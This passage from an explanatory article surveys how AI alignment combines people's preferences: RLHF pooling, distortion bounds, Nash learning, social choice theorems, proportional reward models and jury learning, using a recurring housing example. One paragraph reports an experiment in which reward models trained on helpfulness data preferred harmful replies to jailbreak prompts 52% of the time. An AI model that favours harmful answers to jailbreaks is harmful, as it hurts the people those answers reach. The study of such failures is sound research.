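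Strength of feeling arguably shouldn't decide such questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging also assumes that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's, which nobody can check by watching them choose. These are good reasons to doubt that B must win. But a city that ignores intensity on principle can defend that decision to the minority, while a developer who pools judgements has usually not considered whether intensity should count.

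### Why the spread of preferences matters

Shirali and colleagues work out what pooling leaves out. Let *m* be the average gap between two options, multiplied by β, and let *V* be the variance of that gap across people. The share of people who pick the first option is then roughly

σ(*m*) + ½ × σ″(*m*) × *V*

where σ″ is the curvature of σ. Standard training in effect assumes that the second term is zero. When the average favours B, the curvature is positive, so disagreement raises A's share. In the two-rule example *m* is −2.2, and if all residents had the average preference, A would win only 10% of the comparisons. Disagreement alone lifts it to 57%. The approximation suits modest spreads and overshoots badly in a case this extreme, though it gets the direction right.

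*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the effect as a change in people's weights. Under simplifying assumptions, pooling multiplies each person's utilities by a weight that is higher the less predictable her answers are. Someone who is sure of her answers therefore gets a low weight. She still influences the result, but caring ten times as much adds very little to her influence.

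No standard method can estimate the variance from anonymous comparisons, but Shirali and colleagues show that it becomes possible if developers record which pairs of answers came from the same person. For example, if residents of the two cities answer the question afresh a second time, those who chose A before will choose it again about 95% of the time in the divided city, but only 57% of the time in the uniform one. Pooling hides this difference because it removes the link between each person's answers.

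It can also favour options that nobody wants much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the last slightly prefers medium ones:

| Summary | First group | Second group | Third group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | **1.33** |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | **1.33** |

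Pooling ranks the medium summary first. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", but anyone who cares most about the worst-off reader could call it a fair compromise, because the medium summary is the only one that leaves nobody with zero.

The result can also depend on which pairs annotators happen to see, which is harder to defend. An option looks better if the developer often compares it with weak alternatives. Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to estimate how strongly different groups favoured each answer. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could change the pooled ranking, and for 136 it could change which answer came first. This problem remains even with an unlimited number of comparisons.

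Some disagreement is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling ranks options by average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every option and are independent between options. Lopsided disagreement causes the problems, such as when a majority has a mild preference and the minority who disagree have much more at stake.

### How much average utility can be lost?

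Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, the largest ratio that any population could produce between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. In the two-rule example, the ratio is 0.58 to 0.36, or about 1.6. Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that everybody's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same temperature, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons.

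Some loss is unavoidable. If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ) / (1 − e⁻ᵝ)

which for high temperatures is about half the temperature. At a temperature of 10 it is about 5. The proof uses a population that makes all the options look alike. Suppose about 4.8% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. These numbers balance so that every comparison splits evenly. The developer can only guess which option is special, and with many options the guess will nearly always be wrong. Yet the special option has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other.

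A high ratio need not mean a large loss. In this population, the average loss from a wrong guess is less than 0.04, compared with 0.22 from choosing A over B in the two-rule example. Real temperatures may also be lower. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a person might pick her least favourite option over her favourite 1% of the time, which implies a temperature of about 4.6. The unavoidable distortion is then 2.34, so the best method would provide at least 43% of the achievable average.

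### Nash learning from human feedback

One method achieves this limit exactly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. They then look for a *policy*, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each answer, that no other policy beats more than half the time:

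π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a policy and try to produce the preferred answer. Neither player can do better by changing policy while the other's stays the same.

In the city, residents prefer Amina to Bruno, Bruno to Clara and Clara to Amina, so each applicant loses to another. A model trained on their pooled judgements always picks Bruno. One trained with Nash learning picks Amina 50% of the time, Clara 30% and Bruno 20%, and this mixture wins half its comparisons against each of them. Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures fit a diverse population better. The mixtures also change gradually as the population changes, whereas a small shift in opinion can make a pooled model switch from always giving one answer to always giving another. This is an advantage for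 a chatbot, which can vary its answers, but using a mixture to allocate a single flat means holding a lottery.

The guarantee follows from the shape of the σ curve. Gölz and colleagues show that if one policy wins at least half its comparisons with another, the other's average utility is at most *L*/ℓ times as high, where *L* is the slope of σ at zero, which is ¼, and ℓ is its average slope between zero and β. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the best average utility, so its own average utility is within that factor of the best. The factor equals the unavoidable distortion. The gap between the two slopes is the part of the intensity of people's preferences that their choices don't reveal.

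In the two-rule example, Nash learning still picks A because A wins more than half the comparisons. Its advantage over RLHF appears only with three or more options. When the developer doesn't limit how far training can move the chatbot, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for high temperatures (roughly twice Nash learning's) and at most the square of Nash learning's bound.

### When the model must stay close to its starting point

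Developers normally keep a chatbot close to its starting point, as measured by *KL divergence*, which is how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Gölz and colleagues prove that under this constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with the temperature.

A worked example of the construction has three possible answers and a temperature of 10. Out of every 1,000 people, 999 value answer *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0. The remaining person values only *b*. Nearly all the comparisons the developer collects involve *c*, so the scores of *a* and *b* depend on how often each beats *c*. Answer *b* wins about 0.10% of the time, because of the one person who values it, and *a* wins only about 0.06%. The reward model therefore scores *b* above *a*. People would mostly choose *a* over *b* if asked, but too few comparisons cover that pair to correct the scores.

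This would do no harm if the chatbot could learn to give answer *c*, which has the highest score. But if it almost never produces *c* at the start, and the limit stops training from changing that, training pushes it towards *b*, with an average utility of 0.001, when it could have given *a*, with about 0.1. The result is about 100 times worse than necessary. Nash learning keeps its usual distortion guarantee of about 5, because it compares policies only with others that satisfy the same limit. If the developer chooses the pairs in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound. The same results apply to *direct preference optimisation*, a popular method that skips the separate reward model.

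These results show that RLHF offers no useful guarantee, but they don't show that deployed chatbots lose nearly this much. The exponential case requires comparisons between answers that differ greatly from those the chatbot normally produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the starting model's own answers. They also study one prompt at a time and assume that training can produce any probabilities within the limit, while real reward models must generalise between prompts. Real annotators also differ in how consistent they are.

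A good average does not protect minorities either. A rule that gave 95% of residents everything they want and the other 5% nothing would still have an excellent average. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

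Voting theorists also judge a method by *axioms*, conditions that any acceptable method should satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested pooling against two of them. *Pareto optimality* requires the method to rank one answer above another if everybody prefers the first. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the method to return a ranking that agrees with a majority on every pair, if one exists and the reward model can express it. They showed that pooled Bradley–Terry training and many similar methods violate both axioms when the reward model scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features.

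Training can reverse a preference that everyone shares, and a two-feature version of the proof shows how.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 60% of annotators like detail but care three times as much about warmth, so they rank the answers *a*, *b*, *c*. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. The data also include a near-copy of each answer. Everyone prefers the copy of *c* to *c* itself, the majority because it is very slightly warmer and the minority because it is very slightly less detailed.

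The reward model has to infer how much each feature matters from the pooled results. Answer *a* beats *b* by 60 to 40, and they differ only by one step of detail. Answer *b* also beats *c* by 60 to 40, although *b* is both warmer and one step more detailed. Since the extra warmth seems to have won no votes, the best-fitting model gives warmth no weight and detail a positive weight. It therefore scores the copy below the original *c*, although every annotator prefers the copy. This mistake barely affects the fit because the copy and *c* are nearly identical.

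Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and note that a reward model free to give any score to any answer would satisfy Pareto optimality, as the Borda count does. The unanimity failure therefore comes from combining disagreement with a restricted model. Large reward models are more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features, so how often they fail this way must be tested empirically. Two later papers, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), study how to enforce such axioms.

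### How much do people lose in practice?

An early experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues used real annotations from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer for half the data and the less harmful one for the other half. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful reply 4% of the time, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25% for one trained on both. This compromise came from how the data happened to combine, though a developer might accept something like it. The experiment is only indirect evidence about pooling the judgements of people with different values, because it pooled judgements made under two different instructions.

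Simulations suggest that pooling makes models moderately worse at matching the average preference. Aouad and colleagues simulated personas based on real users and found that standard pooling disagreed with the population's average preference in 12% of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues trained models on the choices of three invented types of user, who wanted long, short or medium-length text. The pooled reward model agreed with the average preference in 89.6% of test cases. A method that used only cases where all three types agreed raised agreement with the average preference to 93.9%, so pooling probably accounted for less than half the errors.

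Wojtowicz and colleagues come closest to measuring what individuals lose. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from the large five-country study by Zhang and colleagues, and calculated how well various methods would serve each of them. Pooled RLHF harmed some annotators, in that a model choosing between answers at random would have served them better. The model with the highest possible average utility also harmed some, so at least part of the harm comes from giving one model to people who want different things, and better estimates of the average would not remove it.

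They also show that the outcome depends on how strongly the developer optimises the model for a high score. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with the probabilities that their scores imply, rather than always giving the higher-scoring one. Under their assumptions, its average effect on each person is the same as if a randomly drawn annotator decided every case. In the two-rule example, such a model would choose A 57% of the time and B 43%, for an average utility of 0.45, compared with 0.36 for a model trained to choose A every time. Much of the minority's loss in that example therefore comes from always choosing A when the scores favour it only narrowly.

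In a small study, Brodkey and colleagues directly measured how well groups were served. They took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and checked the results against ratings they had held back. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.28, so its members got about 78% of what the best single policy for that group would have given them. A method that could serve different groups differently reduced it to 1.08. People probably disagree less sharply about coffee than about who should get a flat, so the losses on contested moral questions could well be larger.

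## Can a better aggregation rule be fair to everyone?

Pooling people's comparisons discards the record of who made each one. A developer who keeps that record can estimate each person's preferences separately, but still has to combine them into one decision rule. Social choice theorists have studied this problem since the 1950s, and three of their theorems concern what any aggregation rule can do.

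### Three theorems about combining preferences

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the only method of combining people's rankings that meets a short list of reasonable-looking demands is a dictatorship, in which society always adopts one particular person's ranking. The method must accept any rankings that people might have of three or more options and turn them into one consistent ranking for society. If everybody ranks one option above another, society's ranking must too. And society's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two.

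Majority voting gives no consistent ranking in the earlier housing example, because most residents prefer Amina to Bruno, most prefer Bruno to Clara, and most prefer Clara to Amina. The Borda count always produces a ranking, and here it puts Bruno first. But if Clara finds a flat elsewhere and leaves the list, Amina beats Bruno by 65% to 35%, although nobody has changed their mind about either of them.

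Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a similar result about honesty in the 1970s. If a rule picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three options could win, then unless the rule is a dictatorship, someone can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences.

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is more constructive. He assumed that individuals and society both judge a gamble by its expected utility, the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. Society must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on this theorem to justify adding utilities. But it doesn't set the weights or explain how to compare one person's utility with another's. The economist Peter Diamond also objected to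 judging society's choices by expected utility. If Amina and Bruno would gain equally from a flat, the sum is the same whether the city tosses a coin or gives the flat to Amina, yet many people would think the coin toss fairer.

### Do the assumptions hold for AI systems?

Much of Arrow's setting applies to a chatbot. It has far more than three possible answers, and a reward model puts them all in one consistent ranking. A developer who knows only how people rank the answers therefore cannot meet all of Arrow's other conditions. Pooling violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because people's views of a third answer can change the order of two others.

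Arrow's theorem no longer applies if the developer knows how much each person values each answer on a common scale, because adding up the utilities then gives a consistent ranking without a dictator. Such a scale is hard to establish. Developers usually infer the strength of a preference from how consistently a person chooses, so a careless annotator looks like one with weak preferences.

Under a *random dictatorship*, the developer draws one person at random and does what she wants. Nobody gains from lying about her preferences, because her report matters only if she is drawn, and then she gets what she asked for. Gibbard later showed that if people may have any preferences, only random dictatorships both reward honesty and respect unanimous wishes. A chatbot can use chance fairly naturally, since it can vary its answers.

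Some questions also limit the preferences people can have. Suppose the city asks only how many points out of ten to give for need, and each resident has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. If the city uses the median answer, no resident gains by lying. A resident who wants more points than the median can change it only by naming a number below it, which moves the median further from their favourite.

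Most disputes about values involve several such scales at once. Taking the median on each still gives no individual a reason to lie. But *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) points out that groups can manipulate this method, and that a majority whose members agree with each other always gets the outcome it wants.

How much dishonesty matters in practice depends on who takes part. A paid annotator comparing travel tips has little reason to lie, but a tenants' association helping to set the weights on a housing list has good reason to.

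### One city, four housing rules

A numerical example makes the drawbacks of each compromise easier to see. Suppose a city has to choose one of four housing rules, and its residents fall into three groups that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population. The table gives the utility of each rule to a member of each group, on a scale that lets the city compare utilities across people.

| Housing rule | 50% group | 30% group | 20% group | Average |
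|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | **0.53** |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

If the city maximises average utility, it picks P. That leaves the 20% group with nothing and the 30% group with almost nothing, for an average only 0.03 higher than R's. The result also depends on people reporting their utilities honestly. If the 30% group reported utilities of 0 for P and 0.6 for R, instead of the true 0.1 and 0.5, R would win by 0.53 to 0.50, and its members would get five times as much utility as under P.

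*Maximin*, which means making the worst-off as well off as possible, selects R. The average loss here is small, although members of the 50% group get only half of what P would give them. The loss could be much larger in other cases. For example, maximin would also select R over a rule that gave 80% of residents 0.95 and the rest 0.49, because only gains for the worst-off count.

The Borda count also picks R. If everyone answers honestly and the 50% group splits evenly between Q and S, R wins 67% of its comparisons on average and P wins 60%. But if the 50% group falsely reports the order P, S, Q, R, then P comes first and the group's members get 1 instead of 0.5. Nash learning, which Gölz and colleagues identify with an older voting rule called maximal lotteries, does not settle the choice between P and R, because they tie with each other and neither loses to any other option.

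Under a random dictatorship, the city adopts P with probability 50%, Q with 30% and S with 20%. In expectation, the three groups get 0.5, 0.35 and 0.29. Each group has influence in proportion to its size and no reason to lie, but R would give every group at least as much and two of them more. R can never win because it is nobody's first choice. Feffer and colleagues cite Richard Zeckhauser's proof that no voting system that relies on self-interested votes can rule out such missed improvements unless it is a dictatorship.

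The draw might also land on S, which gives 80% of residents nothing. Critics have long complained that random dictatorship leaves too much to chance, and that one person's preferences are a poor basis for major decisions. This complaint is weaker if the city draws a new resident for each flat, since the luck evens out over hundreds of flats.

Choosing between P and R means deciding whether a gain of 0.03 in average utility justifies leaving a fifth of residents with nothing. None of the theorems settles that. Harsanyi's comes closest, but a city could accept it and still choose R by giving the smaller groups more weight.

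### Early systems for cars, kidneys and food

Researchers were building systems to combine people's moral judgements years before today's chatbots. The largest used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people to estimate how much weight each person gave to 23 features, such as the number of victims and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They then averaged the weights. In a new dilemma, the system would choose the outcome that scored highest under these averages.

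In tests with two possible outcomes, the system's choice matched that of a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time, and with ten outcomes it matched 95.1% of the time. These figures measure how well the average stands in for a vote among the models, but not how well the models describe real people, who had answered only about 14 questions each. In a simulation with 20 voters, 30 answers per voter produced the right winner only 84% of the time.

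Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, under their model of choice, nearly every common voting rule would produce the same winner. The result avoids Arrow's problem only because the model summarises the population as a single average voter with some random noise. This assumption rules out the circular majorities that can occur in a real population.

Averaging weights also disadvantages minorities. Feffer and colleagues studied two groups, each united internally, and looked only at the cases on which the groups disagreed. They treated each group's weights as an arrow and the average as an arrow between the two. When the arrows are at right angles, the groups disagree on half of all cases, and by the paper's formula a minority of 30% gets its way in about 26% of those disputes. When the arrows are 150 degrees apart, the groups disagree on five cases in six, and the minority's share falls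 to about 13%. Strategic reporting makes this worse, because the majority can always cancel out the minority's influence by exaggerating in the opposite direction, and it wins every dispute whenever the two sides reach a stable outcome.

Kidney exchanges let patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with each other. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) gave public opinion a much smaller role. Their algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants and used people's preferences only to break ties.

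The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about a patient should and should not count. Age was the most common answer for what should count, though the survey had given it as an example. Another 289 people then compared eight patient profiles. They chose a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness in 94% of the comparisons that included that profile. In simulations, the resulting weights made a difference to patients with hard-to-match blood types, but changing the exact weights had little effect if the profiles stayed in the same order.

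That last finding partly answers an objection from Noothigattu and colleagues, who pointed out that a 90% chance of preferring a younger patient doesn't make that patient nine times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept. They recruited participants online and said a real exchange would need to involve doctors, policymakers and patients.

WeBuildAI, a system for 412 Food Rescue that Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit and colleagues described in 2019, involved people with a stake in its decisions. 412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh non-profit that takes donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared possible destinations for a donation. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers and combined the models' rankings with a Borda count. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on WeBuildAI,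 report that many participants answered as many as 100 questions, and that the models predicted about 90% of their comparisons. These participants knew far more about food donation than visitors to a website know about car crashes. But there were only a few dozen, so the balance between donors and recipients among them could easily affect where the food went.

### Impact space

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues proposed a framework in which a designer can compare many aggregation rules directly by their effects on people. They assume that every option has measurable features and that a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of those features. The effects of a model that chooses between pairs of options then reduce to one short list of numbers, its *impact vector*:

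impact = the average over all cases of (*p* − ½) × (features of the first option − features of the second)

Here *p* is the probability that the model picks the first option. A model that tosses a coin has an impact of zero. The designer calculates what a model does for a particular person by multiplying each number in the impact vector by that person's weight for the feature and adding the results.

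Suppose a housing model faces two kinds of case equally often. In one, the first applicant scores four points higher than the second on need and two points lower on waiting, and the model picks her 90% of the time. In the other, the first applicant scores one point lower on need and three points higher on waiting, and the model picks her 60% of the time. The impact vector is (0.75, −0.25), so the people the model houses have on average 0.75 points more need and 0.25 points less waiting than people chosen by coin toss. A resident who gives both criteria a weight of one gains 0.5. A resident who gives need a weight of one and waiting a weight of four loses 0.25.

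Each aggregation rule is a way of choosing a point in the same *impact space*, the set of all achievable impact vectors. This set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable, and it has flat sides. Maximising average utility is therefore a standard linear optimisation problem. Exactly one model achieves each point inside the set, apart from differences that never affect a decision.

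**Rewarding honesty.** Economists call a rule *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that under a strategyproof rule, other people's reports determine which impacts are available to a person, and the rule gives her the one she likes best. One such rule holds a separate vote on each kind of case and counts only which side each person prefers, so nobody gains by exaggerating. Random dictatorship has the same average effects as a vote of this kind. A single model that makes some of its choices at random can replace its lottery and give each person the same expected utility, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

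Pooled training also rewards honesty if annotators are perfectly consistent and the model picks each answer with the probability its scores imply. Annotators whose choices are noisy can gain by exaggerating how much they care. If the developer trains the model always to give the top-scoring answer, annotators have the same incentives to lie as under the Borda count.

Honesty can be expensive. If a few people care a great deal about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, a random dictatorship mostly follows the mild preference. In the worst case it delivers almost none of the achievable utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the actual loss on four sets of human choices, including the WeBuildAI and Moral Machine data:

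| Subject | Average share of people on the majority side | Loss under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 76% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 71% | 41.8% |

The loss is measured as a share of the best possible average gain over tossing a coin. It was smaller where people agreed more, and far below the worst case. The trolley figure is the least reliable, because the models of individual people predicted only 60% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing, compared with 88% for kidneys. These errors probably make people look more divided than they are. The food figure is based on 19 participants.

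These numbers describe the utility of the respondents in the kidney study, who were choosing between other people as patients. A loss of 15.7% means that the rule made more decisions that respondents disagreed with. It does not measure anyone's health.

**Limiting harm.** A designer can also maximise average utility while letting nobody fall below a set floor. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. A floor of zero ensures that nobody does worse than under a coin toss. The highest floor that everyone can reach gives maximin. Between these two, the designer can set each person's floor at what that person would get from a random dictatorship, which avoids the kind of waste that ruled out R in the four-rule example.

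However, floors can bring back the incentive to lie. If the city with four housing rules requires an expected utility of at least 0.3 for everyone, its best choice is a lottery with a 40% chance of P and a 60% chance of R, which gives the 20% group 0.3. If that group's members claimed that R was worth only 0.3 to them, the city would have to adopt R outright, and their true utility would rise to 0.5.

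On the chatbot data, random dictatorship, like pooling and average maximisation, left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. A floor of zero removed this harm, but raising the floor towards zero lowered average utility. Most of that loss came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with the rest, which left nearly everybody else worse off. Whether that is fair depends on what is at stake for those few. Most people would accept a slightly worse chatbot to spare somebody serious harm, but perhaps not to satisfy somebody's strong dislike of polite greetings.

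The framework does not represent preferences about the overall pattern of decisions, because it adds up utility one case at a time. It would miss the preference of the respondent in Flanigan and Si's work who wanted nobody left out, just as ordinary pairwise comparisons do.

### Giving each view its share

A proportional rule gives a group with 20% of the population about 20% of the influence. Random dictatorship does this by drawing an individual at random to decide. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of weighted reward models instead. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score the first answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the city where 40% put need first, 35% waiting and 25% local ties, three reward models, one for each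 priority and weighted by those shares, would exactly match the city's split on every comparison between Amina, Bruno and Clara.

The method needs several annotators to judge each pair and a record of how they split, but many datasets keep only the majority's choice. The developer doesn't need to know who the annotators are or sort them into groups.

Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set of reward models can be nearly calibrated however large the population is. The number of models needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted average squared error. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, assuming P ≠ NP, so they build a nearly calibrated one by adding models one at a time. Each new model learns from the disagreement that the earlier ones do not account for.

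They tested this on four datasets, one of which used model scores instead of human annotators. Sets of two to four reward models matched the split of opinion better than any single reward model that always takes a side, even a perfect one, and the improvement levelled off at about six models. Such a single model is fairly easy to beat, because always siding with the majority gives no weight to the minority on any question. But the reward models in each set ranked answers differently, so the method did not just produce copies of one view.

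Matching how residents split on every pair of options does not guarantee matching their choices among three or more. Suppose half a city ranks the applicants Amina, Bruno, Clara and the other half ranks them in reverse. Residents split evenly on every pair, and nobody puts Bruno first. If half the city instead ranks them Bruno, Clara, Amina and the other half ranks them in reverse, residents still split evenly on every pair, but half of them put Bruno first. A developer who sees only anonymous pairwise comparisons can't tell these cities apart, so a set of reward models calibrated to one might misrepresent the other.

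Halpern and colleagues also show that a designer can drop reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of calibration. They offer this as protection against extreme views. However, this measure would not distinguish extreme views from the unusual but reasonable values of a small minority, which might lose the share that proportionality was supposed to give it.

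Proportionality works best when there are many decisions to share out. If the city has 100 flats, it could allocate 40 by need, 35 by waiting time and 25 by local ties, and each group of residents would see its principle applied. With only one flat, it would have to hold a lottery. Even with 100 flats, two applicants in the same position could get different results because different reward models decided their cases. A uniform rule is meant to remove this inconsistency, although a city that announced the shares in advance could at least explain it.

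### Are values the kind of thing one can count?

All these methods begin by counting what people prefer. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that Noothigattu and colleagues in effect use survey data as a proxy for moral facts. If most visitors to a website would sacrifice a homeless man to save an executive, that is evidence about the visitors, but it doesn't show what a car ought to do. The objection applies to the housing list too. A city can reasonably count tastes that need no argument, such as a liking for blue front doors. But a resident who thinks need should come first is making a claim that her neighbours can dispute, and she would want the city to consider her reasons even if nobody else shared her view.

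Noothigattu and colleagues answer that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles, while a machine may have to act in a split second. They think society's combined opinion can approximate the right principles when nobody can specify them. They also quote Vincent Conitzer and colleagues' suggestion that individuals' moral mistakes may cancel out in the aggregate. This suggestion treats votes as evidence about what is right, so the objection that aggregation treats values as tastes doesn't apply to it. But it has the same weakness as the jury theorem, because a prejudice that most people share does not cancel out.

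The need to choose some rule is a good argument against having no rule, but it doesn't show that the rule should come from counting opinions, since an elected council or a court could also choose one. A council that refuses to count opinions still has to make trade-offs between incommensurable values. Counting gives people equal influence, which can be a reason to accept a result without believing that it is correct.

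On this view, a council should use reasons to set the limits and counting to choose within them. The kidney researchers did part of this when they asked which attributes were acceptable before asking anyone to compare patients. Most participants did not consider race acceptable, so nobody's views about race could affect the weights. But the researchers settled the matter by survey, and a more prejudiced sample might have let race in, whereas a council could exclude it on principle. Sometimes the limits leave only one option, and no counting is needed. In the four-rule example, P, Q and S each leave at least one group with nothing, so a council that excluded such rules on principle would have to choose R.

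Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their floors and weights concentrate power in whoever sets them, and leave open who that should be. Feffer and colleagues doubt that better aggregation alone can reconcile people with radically different values, and want them to debate the issues as well as vote. Debate can at least change what people want before they vote, and it gives the resident with an unpopular argument a chance to persuade the others.

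## Can one model show several perspectives or adapt to each person?

Any aggregation rule leaves some people with a result they would not have chosen. A chatbot can sometimes avoid this by giving one person several answers, or by giving different people different answers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a simple game to explain the advantage of adapting to each user. A model chooses between two answers for a user drawn at random. If it chooses before the user is known, it can do no better than the answer most people prefer, but if it chooses afterwards, it can give each user the answer they prefer.

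In the earlier example, 60% of people mildly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B. If A and B are two ways of answering a question, giving everyone the best single answer produces an average utility of 0.58. Giving each user the answer they prefer raises the average to 0.76 and leaves no one worse off. If A and B are housing rules, the city can't reach 0.76, because one rule has to apply to everyone.

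A decision is *separable* when each person's result mainly affects that person, and *shared* when one result binds everyone.

| Decision | Who bears the result | Can it differ from person to person? |
|---|---|---|
| How a chatbot explains the housing list to Clara | Mostly Clara | Yes |
| Which comments a website hides from one reader | Mostly that reader | Yes |
| How a chatbot words a doctor's notes | The doctor and the patient | Only within limits that protect the patient |
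| Which comments the website deletes | The writer and every reader | No |
| Who gets the next flat | Every applicant | No |

Steering a model towards a chosen outlook doesn't settle a shared decision either, since somebody has to choose the outlook. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) had five models judge applicants from an old German dataset of consumer credit decisions. On a balanced set of 600 cases, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%, and both were right only about half the time. Every applicant would prefer GPT-5.4-mini, but the bank chooses one policy for all of them.

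### Choosing a jury

Deleting comments was the test case for an early attempt to control whose judgement a model follows. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 annotators had rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. If any rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", the annotators disagreed with each other 36% of the time. A standard classifier learns the majority's view and hides the disagreement. Jury learning works differently:

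1. The researchers train a model to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment, based on the text, that annotator's earlier ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to.
2. A moderator describes who should fill the seats on a jury, such as six women and six men.
3. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
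4. It takes the median of these averages as the verdict.

If three juries averaged 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4, the verdict would be 1.1, which counts as toxic, and the moderator would see that one of the three juries disagreed. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would supply by default. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. Predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. That error is still large, since a single point can separate a harmless comment from a toxic one. Taking the median protects the verdict when predictions are wrong for a few jurors, but not when they are wrong for most.

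The jurors also never hear the case or each other's arguments, and a moderator could keep changing who sits on the jury until it gave the verdict they wanted. Gordon and colleagues imagine a community agreeing on the jury's makeup, which would help. The method makes the choice of jurors visible, which is better than a majority vote hidden in the training data, but somebody still needs the right to choose them.

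Developers can also keep disagreement in the training data without appointing a jury. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 27,375 ratings of models' answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and fine-tuned models on them in several ways. Preserving the raters' disagreement reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than majority voting did. This figure is relative, so if majority voting cut toxicity by 10 points, preserving disagreement would cut it by about 15. Using a five-point scale reduced toxicity by about 22% more than using a yes-or-no question.

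A likely reason is that majority voting discards the objections of the minority who found an answer offensive. The choice of raters also matters, since men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. But lower toxicity does not necessarily mean fairer representation, because a model that avoids every answer someone objects to may also avoid answers that most people wanted.

### Showing several views at once

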